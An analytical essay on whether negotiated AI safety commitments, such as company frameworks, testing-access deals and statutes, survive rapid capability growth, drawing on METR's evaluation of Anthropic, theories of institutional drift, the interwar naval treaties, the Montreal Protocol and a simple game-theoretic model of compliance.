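# Do negotiated AI safety norms hold when capabilities change quickly?

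## What developers and regulators have agreed, and what it means for an agreement to hold

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have accepted a growing set of limits on how they develop, test and release them. Some are promises to a government, some are policies a company wrote for itself, and a few are law. All are forms of negotiated restraint, meaning limits on development or release that a developer accepts by agreement with a government or other developers, whether or not they are legally binding.

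Each limit is based on an estimate of what models can do, and that estimate soon goes out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, contrasts the pace of AI with that of the US Congress, which can take several years to act. He worries that even the early policy steps now under way are at least a year behind the technology. It is still unclear whether an agreement that parties reach at one level of capability can hold at the next.

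### The parties and what they want

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability level of the day. Amodei's essay gives a fair idea of what Anthropic would like from regulation. He asks for mandatory third-party testing of every model above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block a release based on the results, but only for those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. This goes well beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic backed in 2025. Anthropic presumably likes the proposal partly because it would also bind its competitors.

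Governments want warning of dangerous models and some means of acting on it. They also want the economic and strategic gains, and the two aims pull against each other even inside one administration. Amodei credits the Trump administration with an executive order that gives government a somewhat larger role in AI. Yet when he called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

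Testing AI models requires expertise, which public testing institutes and private outside evaluators provide. The institutes are government bodies with technical staff, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which built a widely adopted open-source framework for evaluating models. The most prominent outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems perform long tasks and assesses the risks they pose. Both kinds of tester need access to the model, ideally before its release, and to whatever the developer knows about it.

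METR had that access at Anthropic for 11 weeks, while its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but without most of the reasons for them.

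Anthropic has since said that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which would make them embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with this kind of access. But that access still depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

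### Five forms of agreement

The loosest form is the public pledge, such as the commitments the White House secured from leading AI companies in 2023 or the White House Accord of September 2026. In a company safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A testing-access agreement sets out what an evaluator may see and publish, as METR's terms with Anthropic did. A negotiated code, such as the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, turns broad legal duties into specific practices that companies can sign up to. A statute applies whether or not the company consents, and Amodei names three on transparency: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

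The forms differ most in who can change the text and what follows a breach. A developer can rewrite its own framework, while changing a statute takes a legislature. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance and often have no mechanism for monitoring it. One form can also replace another, since the companies that made the 2023 pledges intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

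Safety frameworks use their own terms, some of which have spread to the other forms of agreement. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply. An if-then commitment is a promise that takes effect only when a model crosses such a threshold. A pause commitment is stronger, because the developer promises to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready. A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

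### Three tests of stability

An agreement can hold in one sense and fail in another. It passes the compliance test if the parties do what its terms require, the survival test if the terms still require what they did at the start, and the procedure test if the parties made any changes through the agreement's own amendment rules.

| Outcome | Do the parties comply? | Do the terms survive? | Does change follow the procedure? |
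|---|---|---|---|
| Open revision | Yes, with the terms in force | Only in part | Yes |
| Drift | Yes | In wording, though not in effect | Nobody changes the text |
| Quiet non-compliance | No | In wording | No; practice departs from the text |
| Collapse | No | No | No |

Open revision is often healthy, since a rule from 2023 may be wrong for the models of 2026. But when one company owns the document, posting a new version is enough to pass the procedure test. Safety frameworks therefore have to be judged mainly by the survival test, which means comparing the old terms with the new ones to see whether the restraint got weaker.

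Drift occurs when a rule's text stays the same but changing circumstances alter what the rule achieves. A compute threshold, like the one in Amodei's proposal, is clearly vulnerable to this. METR reported that capability growth at Anthropic had sped up sharply since October 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, a regulator who watched only compute would have noticed nothing unusual. Models just under the threshold would have become more capable while every developer remained in compliance.

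Quiet non-compliance is the hardest outcome for outsiders to establish. Wang and colleagues scored companies against the 2023 pledges using only what the companies had published. A zero could mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but didn't disclose it. They acknowledge this limitation, which affects nearly every attempt to audit a voluntary agreement from public documents.

Even with access, whether a company has complied can be a matter of judgement. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better ones.) By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring activity inside its own AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic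 said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's best guess for October was that progress ran at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Four-fifths of a doubling would put AI's contribution at roughly 1.8 times, slightly below the threshold, but this calculation omits the help AI was already giving researchers in the baseline period. The estimate's range is also far wider than the gap between 1.8 and the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably crossed it already. Crossing the threshold would not in itself breach the commitment, which concerns the safeguards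 that should be in place by then. Still, people acting in good faith can disagree about whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the question.

### How fast the ground moves

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's task-completion time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success at a task from how long the task takes a human. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. On the plot as it stood before November 2026, that length had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable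 Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, so a legislature that took two years to pass a law would be regulating very different systems from the ones it first debated.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with people who have little prior context, such as a new hire, on self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do any two hours of office work. Nor is the horizon a sharp cutoff. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, yet on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Each evaluation takes at least one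 to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every notable model.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but results were much weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

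Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than the benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had extrapolated. His argument doesn't cover Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. The doubling rate is probably best read as a measure of how quickly models master well-specified technical work. That may be close to what a regulator cares about for cyberattacks, but it is a looser guide to whether models can run a research programme.

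Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, a dashboard that republishes the data, Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can also change when Epoch refits the index. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced step-by-step "reasoning", compared with 6 points a year for models without it.

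These rates can upset an agreement in several ways, first by changing which risks it needs to cover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. Its November 2026 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also OpenAI's first public model to rate "High" for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Testers who had agreed to look mainly for hacking ability would now need to examine self-improvement as well.

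The new danger can also arise before a model is released, because a model can speed up research while it is still internal. METR's evidence at Anthropic included three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. A government that can only block deployment would act too late. Amodei's proposal partly shares this weakness, since it lists automated research among the risks to test for but would give the government power only over deployment.

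Faster progress also means that a developer loses more ground by pausing. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. At 14 points a year, a two-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. This estimate is rough, since the uncertainty around a single model's score can span several points, but it suggests why a pause commitment becomes harder to keep as rivals catch up. A developer that pauses for a few months may lose its lead, so a competitor clause starts to look attractive.

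Similarly, a company that earns more from each new model gives up more revenue with every month it holds one back. Its customers can also switch to a competitor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists token prices for the new Astra 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, and advertises a higher score than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so it now has to answer to outside investors if it delays a product.

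Actors outside an agreement can also weaken its effect. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models limits what the leading companies can achieve by holding back. If that lag is two years, a six-month delay by those companies gives defenders more time before a dangerous ability spreads. If it is a few months and the open-weight developers have signed nothing, the same delay may mostly let them take the lead. Falling costs also let more people use capable models. OpenAI reports that its cheaper November model, GPT-6.2 Sol, outscores GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. That is the company's own benchmark and is weak evidence about dangerous abilities. But if those become cheaper at a similar rate, an agreement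 among a handful of large companies will cover a shrinking share of the people who can use them.

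## Theories of institutional breakdown, 1859 to 2012, and two treaties that test them

Since the nineteenth century, social scientists have proposed several ways in which technical or economic change might break an institution. Some of their theories imply sudden collapse, others imply that a rule slowly stops working while its text stays the same, and a few leave room for agreements that get stronger as conditions change. Most of these theorists had factories, welfare programmes or medieval cities in mind, so this section also tests their ideas against two international treaties. One limited warships and lapsed after 14 years. The other limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties tightened it twice within five years.

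### Marx, Ogburn and lag

Marx gave the best-known early version in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He held that people produce within relations, known in legal terms as property relations, that suit a particular stage of their productive forces. These relations at first help the forces develop, but the forces keep growing until the relations become "fetters" on them. A period of social revolution follows, in which law and politics change to match the new economic base.

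In Marx's view, an institution lasts while it helps production and breaks once it holds production back. He gave no timetable, saying only that the wider transformation would come "sooner or later", and that no social order perishes before all the productive forces it has room for have developed. A defender of the theory can therefore explain any surviving institution by supposing that it still has room for productive forces to develop.

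The American sociologist William Ogburn made a more modest claim in *Social Change* (1922), which introduced the term "cultural lag". He argued that material culture, such as machines and buildings, usually changes first, and that the laws and customs people use to manage it follow after a delay. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery spread through the United States from about 1870 and injured many workers, but courts kept applying liability rules from an age of small workshops and simple tools. Most states began to pass workers' compensation laws only around 1910. Ogburn's theory predicts decades of avoidable harm in such cases, but no revolution. Amodei's complaint that AI policy is at least a year behind the technology is a cultural-lag argument with a much shorter lag.

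Critics of both theories object to their technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops on its own and institutions merely respond. Laws, subsidies and markets also influence which technologies people build. *The Violence of Abstraction* (Sayer, 1987) points out that the Preface never defines the material productive forces, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen treated as primary in Marx's theory of history. This makes the Preface especially vulnerable to the objection, because without a definition an analyst can nearly always blame a breakdown on some earlier technical change. Lag also can't explain why one rule breaks under pressure while another adapts, which is what anyone drafting an AI agreement most needs to know.

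### How an institution can undermine itself

Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, want to explain how an institution can bring about its own end. This is a puzzle in game theory because in a self-enforcing institution, each party does best by keeping to it, given what the others do. If nobody has a reason to deviate, it seems that only an outside shock could change the institution.

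Game theorists usually separate parameters, such as the parties' wealth or the number of players, from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Greif and Laitin add the quasi-parameter, a condition that people treat as fixed while an institution operates, but that the institution gradually alters. Small changes in a quasi-parameter affect how much disturbance the institution could withstand, but don't immediately change anyone's behaviour.

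Let q stand for the quasi-parameters, and S(q) for the range of circumstances in which everyone still does best by complying. The behaviour continues as long as circumstances lie inside S(q). An institution is self-reinforcing if it changes q in ways that widen S(q), and self-undermining if it changes q in ways that narrow it. Someone who watched only behaviour would see perfect compliance in both cases until circumstances fell outside S(q).

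Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people don't adjust earlier. People know little about the underlying conditions, so they infer what others will do from what others have always done. Attention is scarce, and rules exist partly to save people from rethinking every decision. Even people who notice the change may be unable to coordinate on something new, because of sunk costs or quarrels over who would gain. The underlying change is therefore gradual but looks abrupt, because a crisis usually reveals it.

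Medieval Genoa is their main example. From 1096 the city's strongest clans governed it together through elected consuls. Each of the two leading clans expected the other to seize control if it could, but neither tried because the other was strong enough to fight. While this mutual deterrence held, the clans cooperated in trade, and Genoa grew rich. But wealth made the city more worth seizing, so the clans fortified their quarters, built networks of clients and taught their members to avenge any insult to the clan.

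The peace survived all this for a while, partly because Emperor Frederick Barbarossa gave the clans a common enemy when he began trying to regain control of northern Italy in 1154. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew him away, and Genoa fell into a long civil war. Greif and Laitin point out that Genoa had also faced no imperial threat before 1154, yet had stayed at peace. The absence of a threat led to war only once the city had become richer. The comparison is neat, but it covers only one city, and other things may have changed between the two periods.

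In 1194 the next Emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to repair their political system by hiring a *podestà*, an outsider who governed for one year with his own soldiers and judges. He received his high wage only at the end of a successful term, and a clan that took over the city would have no reason to pay him, so his threat to side against any aggressor was credible. The system contained the clans' rivalry but did not reduce it. They kept arming and recruiting, and by the fifteenth century about 30 clan-like alliances dominated the city. Eventually a podestà could no longer maintain the balance of power among them, and the system collapsed.

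Venice at first had similar fights, over the office of Doge. From the late eleventh century, its institutions spread the gains evenly among the clans, and each clan expected the others to use force against anyone who tried to take over. Growth then gave every clan more to lose from a coup. Both cities got rich under their institutions, but wealth weakened only Genoa's.

An institution can also become more stable as it becomes less useful. Greif and Laitin suggest that a successful public pension system lengthens lives and lets people have fewer children. This leaves more pensioners for each worker, so the scheme pays a worse return, but political support for it still rises because more voters are old. An AI safety framework that has stopped reducing risk might likewise keep attracting support from companies that find it convenient.

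The theory's weakness is that quasi-parameters are much easier to find after a collapse than before one. Greif and Laitin acknowledge that the line between a parameter, a variable and a quasi-parameter depends on empirical observation. They also assume that the parties fail to notice or understand what is changing. AI developers watch model capability very closely, so capability is a poor quasi-parameter. A company's dependence on revenue from the next release may be a better one. If a credible safety policy wins customers, it helps the company grow, which makes each later pause more expensive.

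### Changing what a rule does without changing its text

Breakdown is only one way for a rule to fail. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that most welfare programmes in the United States had survived but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. In the 1990s many scholars had concluded that welfare states had survived the attacks of conservative governments, because the main programmes were still on the books. Hacker thought this overlooked the loss of coverage. Designers had built the American programmes for families with one male earner in steady work. Since the 1970s the pay of less skilled men had fallen, layoffs had more often become permanent, and divorce and single parenthood had become more common.

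Hacker calls this drift, and his most important point is that it can be deliberate. His example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 law on workplace benefits. One clause, which almost nobody noticed at the time, exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. This is an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength and the many points at which a bill can fail. As the number of uninsured people grew, the clause kept blocking the states' attempts to help them.

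An AI company that preferred weak rules could do the same by praising an existing rule, complying with it in full and opposing every update while models improved. Counting repealed rules would not detect this, so anyone studying drift has to measure what a rule achieves.

Hacker distinguishes drift from three other kinds of change. In conversion, people turn an existing rule to new purposes. In layering, they leave the old rule alone and add new ones. In revision, they formally reform, replace or abolish the old rule. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, use nearly the same list but call the replacement of old rules by new ones "displacement". They describe how the YMCA started with a mainly religious mission and became a broad community organisation, which is conversion. Their example of drift is Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which held on to power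 partly by declining to reassign parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities.

Both works use two conditions to try to predict which kind of change will occur. These are how easily opponents can veto a formal change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their scheme from Hacker's, but its predictions differ from his for every combination of these conditions.

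| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Hacker: drift. Mahoney and Thelen: layering | Hacker: conversion. Mahoney and Thelen: drift |
| **Weak vetoes** | Hacker: layering. Mahoney and Thelen: displacement | Hacker: revision. Mahoney and Thelen: conversion |

The disagreement comes from two ideas of how drift happens. Hacker thinks it happens when opponents can change neither a rule's text nor how it is applied, so the rule stays the same while the world changes. Mahoney and Thelen associate drift with neglect, which requires someone with the discretion to neglect the rule. They cite American workplace safety law, whose results have varied widely with how vigorously each administration enforced it. They also think veto players can block conversion, because those players' power extends to how people apply a rule.

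Hacker's placement seems more accurate for AI rules based on a number, such as a compute threshold, because an official has almost nothing to interpret. Mahoney and Thelen's version fits better for a company framework that refers to "adequate" safeguards, since the company can keep the word and loosen its meaning.

### When norms disappear

Scholars of international relations have asked a similar question about norms, the shared standards of behaviour that states expect of one another. In 2012, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn examined why some norms disappear, including those against hiring mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) returns to the subject with six case studies and a set of conditions.

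In their account, challengers frequently try to negotiate a change to a norm that belongs to an international organisation or treaty system, but simply stop complying with one that doesn't. The challenge is more likely to succeed if the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. What happens next depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. If the norm is vague and the environment stable, states can reinterpret it to cover fewer situations, and it survives in that narrower form. A precise norm in a changing environment disappears because states have no room to reinterpret it.

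Precise commitments in an AI agreement are easier to check than vague ones. But if Panke and Petersohn are right, precise commitments are also more likely to break down when models improve quickly and the commitments' opponents are strong. An agreement could partly avoid this problem by pairing precise terms with a quick way to change them.

Other scholars doubt that norms die. *Why norms rarely die* replies to the 2012 article, among others, and argues that the norms in question are still alive. Compliance goes up and down, states shift their interpretations, and they create exceptions or extend a norm to new kinds of behaviour. Deitelhoff (2013) described how the field studied the spread of norms in the 1990s and later came to find norms eroding or already dead.

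Part of the dispute is about how to measure a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that researchers judge it by legal standing, by compliance or by how far states agree about the norm, and often reach competing conclusions. Two of these measures conflict in the case of submarine warfare. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the main naval powers agreed, with no expiry date, that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany largely abandoned this rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Judged by compliance, the norm had collapsed by the end of 1941, but the rule was still legally in force after the war.

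### The naval limits, 1922 to 1936

The rule on submarines was a late addition to a much larger system of naval limits. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which halted a race in battleship building. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3 among the top three. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed to build none for ten years. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers.

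Japan's negotiators had wanted 70% of the American figure but settled for 60%. In return, the treaty banned new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet would have to fight far from a well-equipped base, so Japan could hope to defend its own waters with fewer ships.

The parties largely kept the limits on capital ships and scrapped many vessels. But they had set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. A cruiser only had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry guns of 8 inches or less. The big navies soon built cruisers right up to these limits, so the maximum became the standard design. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to cap the totals but failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan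 12, and also limited destroyers and submarines.

Greif and Laitin's idea of self-undermining fits the cruiser race well. The treaty pushed much of the money and rivalry that had gone into battleships into cruisers, the next class down. This was also drift in Hacker's terms, since the text stayed the same while the overall restraint weakened. Mahoney and Thelen would expect layering under a rule with exact numbers that nobody could change without the others' consent, and the London limits were a new layer on top of the old treaty. Both placements in the table were therefore right about the treaty, at different times. The cruiser race also shows that drift can be repaired, although in this case it took eight years and two conferences.

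States found ways around even exact numerical limits. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to be smaller and fall outside the limit. The London treaty closed that gap. Japan then built the *Mogami* class with 6.1-inch guns, so the ships counted as light cruisers, but designed them to take 8-inch guns later. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers also violated the treaty limits outright by exceeding 10,000 tons without any announcement.

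On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It walked out of the follow-up conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year. Britain, the United States and France signed a successor that restricted the size of individual ships but dropped the ratios. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the old maximum tonnage.

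Japan left lawfully. The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. The ending therefore passes the procedure test, even though the terms completely failed the survival test. Greif and Laitin mention in a footnote that far fewer kinds of behaviour are self-enforcing if everyone knows when an institution will end. The naval treaty had no certain end, but planners on all sides knew the date after which a party could leave and could prepare for it.

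There is some evidence that technology broke the treaty. Aircraft improved greatly between 1922 and 1936, and the treaty capped carriers but not the planes on them. Warships could also travel further, which eroded the protection that distance gave Japan. The Japanese delegation was evidently worried about carriers, since in the 1934 talks it proposed abolishing them on the grounds that they were offensive weapons.

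The political explanation is stronger. Part of the Japanese navy rejected the 60% ratio from the beginning, before any of these technical changes. In 1930 the government of Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the London limits over the objections of the naval general staff. Opponents accused the government of infringing the Emperor's command of the armed forces, and a nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. By 1934 officers hostile to the treaties had pushed many of their supporters out of senior posts. Japan's central demand that year was a common upper limit for the leading navies. This was a demand for equal status, which no adjustment for new technology would have met.

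The treaty provided for technical change. Article 21 called for a conference about eight years after the treaty came into force, to consider what changes scientific developments might require, and the parties revised the limits even sooner. When Japan gave notice, battleships were still the usual measure of naval power, and carriers displaced them only during the war that followed. Ogburn's lag therefore cannot explain why the treaty ended, because its main subject, the battleship, was not yet obsolete.

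But the politics had a material side. For years the United States had built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, so Japan had more than 60% of American naval strength. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to the full limits, which could leave Japan with only the ratio it had agreed to. A commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise restraint, may therefore have reinforced the quarrel about status. Greif and Laitin's theory also fits better if the quasi-parameter is political. Each naval agreement gave its Japanese opponents a grievance to organise around, and the balance between the navy's factions shifted until compliance no longer suited the people in charge.

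Panke and Petersohn's conditions correctly predict how the naval treaty ended. Nobody could reinterpret a ratio of 5:5:3 as equality, and the surrounding order was changing fast, so the limit disappeared outright. Their condition about strength fits less well, since Britain and the United States together were far stronger than Japan. A party with a legal exit doesn't need to be stronger than the defenders, only willing to bear the consequences of leaving. Hacker's and Mahoney and Thelen's theories don't account for this either, because they mostly describe laws and programmes that actors cannot leave so easily. Voluntary AI commitments are closer to the naval treaty in this respect, because a dissatisfied developer that can withdraw a promise has no need to let it drift.

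### The Montreal Protocol, 1987 to 1992

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, aerosols and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, although researchers had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The parties then quickly tightened the protocol's targets.

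| Decision | Target for the main CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 |

The parties could move this fast because Article 2 let them use a regular meeting to adjust the schedule for a chemical already on the protocol's list. They had to seek consensus first. If that failed, two-thirds of the parties present and voting could decide, provided they also accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after formal notification, and no national parliament had to ratify it. A separate article required expert panels to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, beginning in 1990, so the question of tightening came up regularly.

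Mahoney and Thelen's scheme fits this case well. Exact numbers left little discretion, the voting rule weakened the veto, and new schedules displaced old ones. The parties reached consensus in 1990 and 1992 and never needed to vote, but a country that considered holding out knew it could lose a vote. The theory does not explain where veto strength comes from. Mahoney and Thelen treat it as part of the political context, but the drafters at Montreal chose it for this one subject.

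A fast procedure would have achieved little if the producers had fought every adjustment. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of new American regulation receded. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so no company wanted to switch alone, but binding limits would create a market for the substitutes. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in CFC use. Later that month an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over the populated northern latitudes as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

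Once chemical companies had invested in replacements for CFCs, they had reason to favour an earlier end to the cheaper CFCs. Users also found substitutes. In 1988 AT&T announced that a solvent derived from citrus fruit could replace a CFC in cleaning some of its electronic circuit boards. This clearly fits Hacker's observation that policies last longer when they lead organisations to make large investments that depend on them. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the protocol was self-reinforcing. Its limits encouraged research that lowered the cost of complying, so compliance made sense in a wider range of circumstances and the parties could accept stricter limits.

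The protocol's trade rules also gave countries more reason to join over time. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside the agreement, so each new member shrank the export market for those that stayed out. Developing countries received a ten-year delay and, from 1990, help from a fund that started at $160 million for three years and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The naval treaties had offered Japan's navy no comparable incentive, since no part of it gained more from the limits over time.

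The protocol's design was only partly responsible for its success. The scientific findings of 1988 came from outside the protocol, and without them its parties might have stopped at a 50% cut. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and were well placed to sell the replacements. The theory of self-reinforcement can describe this success afterwards, but nobody could have used it in 1987 to predict how much the substitutes would cost. AI developers have no obvious equivalent of a substitute chemical, because the abilities that worry governments are often the ones that customers pay for. For example, a model that can find security flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker.

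Panke and Petersohn's conditions are incomplete but not wrong. The CFC limits were precise and their environment changed quickly, yet they got stricter. By 1990 no challenger was strong enough to overturn the protocol, so the combination of conditions that destroys norms never occurred. The parties had also found a way to update precise numbers without reinterpreting them, an option missing from a choice between vague and brittle norms.

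The quick procedure covered only chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, the parties needed an amendment, which bound a country only after that country had ratified it. They used amendments to add chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride in 1990 and hydrochlorofluorocarbons in 1992. Companies had adopted hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which damage ozone less than CFCs, as temporary substitutes. A similar AI agreement could lower its threshold for hacking ability within months, but if its list of dangers left out AI systems that speed up AI research, adding them would require every party's consent again.

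## When a promise is worth keeping as stakes and power shift, 1971 to 2020

Greif and Laitin described a range of circumstances in which everyone still does best by complying, but they didn't quantify it, so a negotiator can't use their theory to work out how much change an agreement will survive. Economists who study cartels have a simple way to calculate that limit, and a cartel faces much the same problem as AI developers that have promised restraint. All the members gain if everyone holds back, but each could gain more by cheating while the others comply, and no court will enforce the deal. Political scientists who study war have added a second calculation, for cases in which one side expects to get weaker.

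### The condition for keeping a promise

To see when an agreement is self-enforcing, suppose two parties decide in each period, say each year, whether to comply. Let s be a party's gain per period when both comply, compared with having no agreement. Let d be the one-off extra gain from breaking the agreement while the other party still complies. Let δ (delta) be the weight a party puts on the next period. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit today.

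If a breach ends the agreement for good, the party that broke it gains d now and loses s in every later period. In today's terms, that loss is

δs + δ²s + δ³s + … = δs/(1 − δ)

so the party does best to comply as long as d is no larger than δs/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and s = 1, the loss is 9. If d is 6, the agreement holds with some room to spare.

| Change to the example | Gain from a breach | Loss from a breach | Does the agreement hold? |
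|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| d doubles for one period | 12 | 9 | No |
| d and s both double for good | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| The other party notices one period late | 11.4 | 8.1 | No |
| Each period has a 40% chance that one side wins for good | 6 | 1.17 | No |

A temporary doubling of d, the gain from a breach, breaks the agreement because that gain is available now, while the future benefits of restraint are no larger than before. If those benefits double as well, the agreement is as safe as it was. Rapid growth in AI revenue therefore doesn't break an agreement by itself. A developer whose sales have doubled gains more from releasing a risky model, but it may also have twice as much to lose if its rivals stop holding back or customers stop trusting it. The agreement is at risk when the gain from a breach grows before the benefits of restraint do, as it might when a new model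 would put its owner ahead of everyone for a few months.

Late detection weakens an agreement in two ways. The cheater collects its gain in two periods, for a total of 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4, and its losses start one period later.

The chance that one side wins permanently, ending the agreement and its benefits, has by far the largest effect. If that chance is 40% in each period, a party should weight the next period's benefit by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 instead of 0.9, and the loss from a breach falls to 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. Even a 5% chance would break the agreement in this example. The calculation assumes that cheating today doesn't affect who eventually wins. If cheating improves a party's odds, as a head start in AI research might, the temptation to cheat is even greater.

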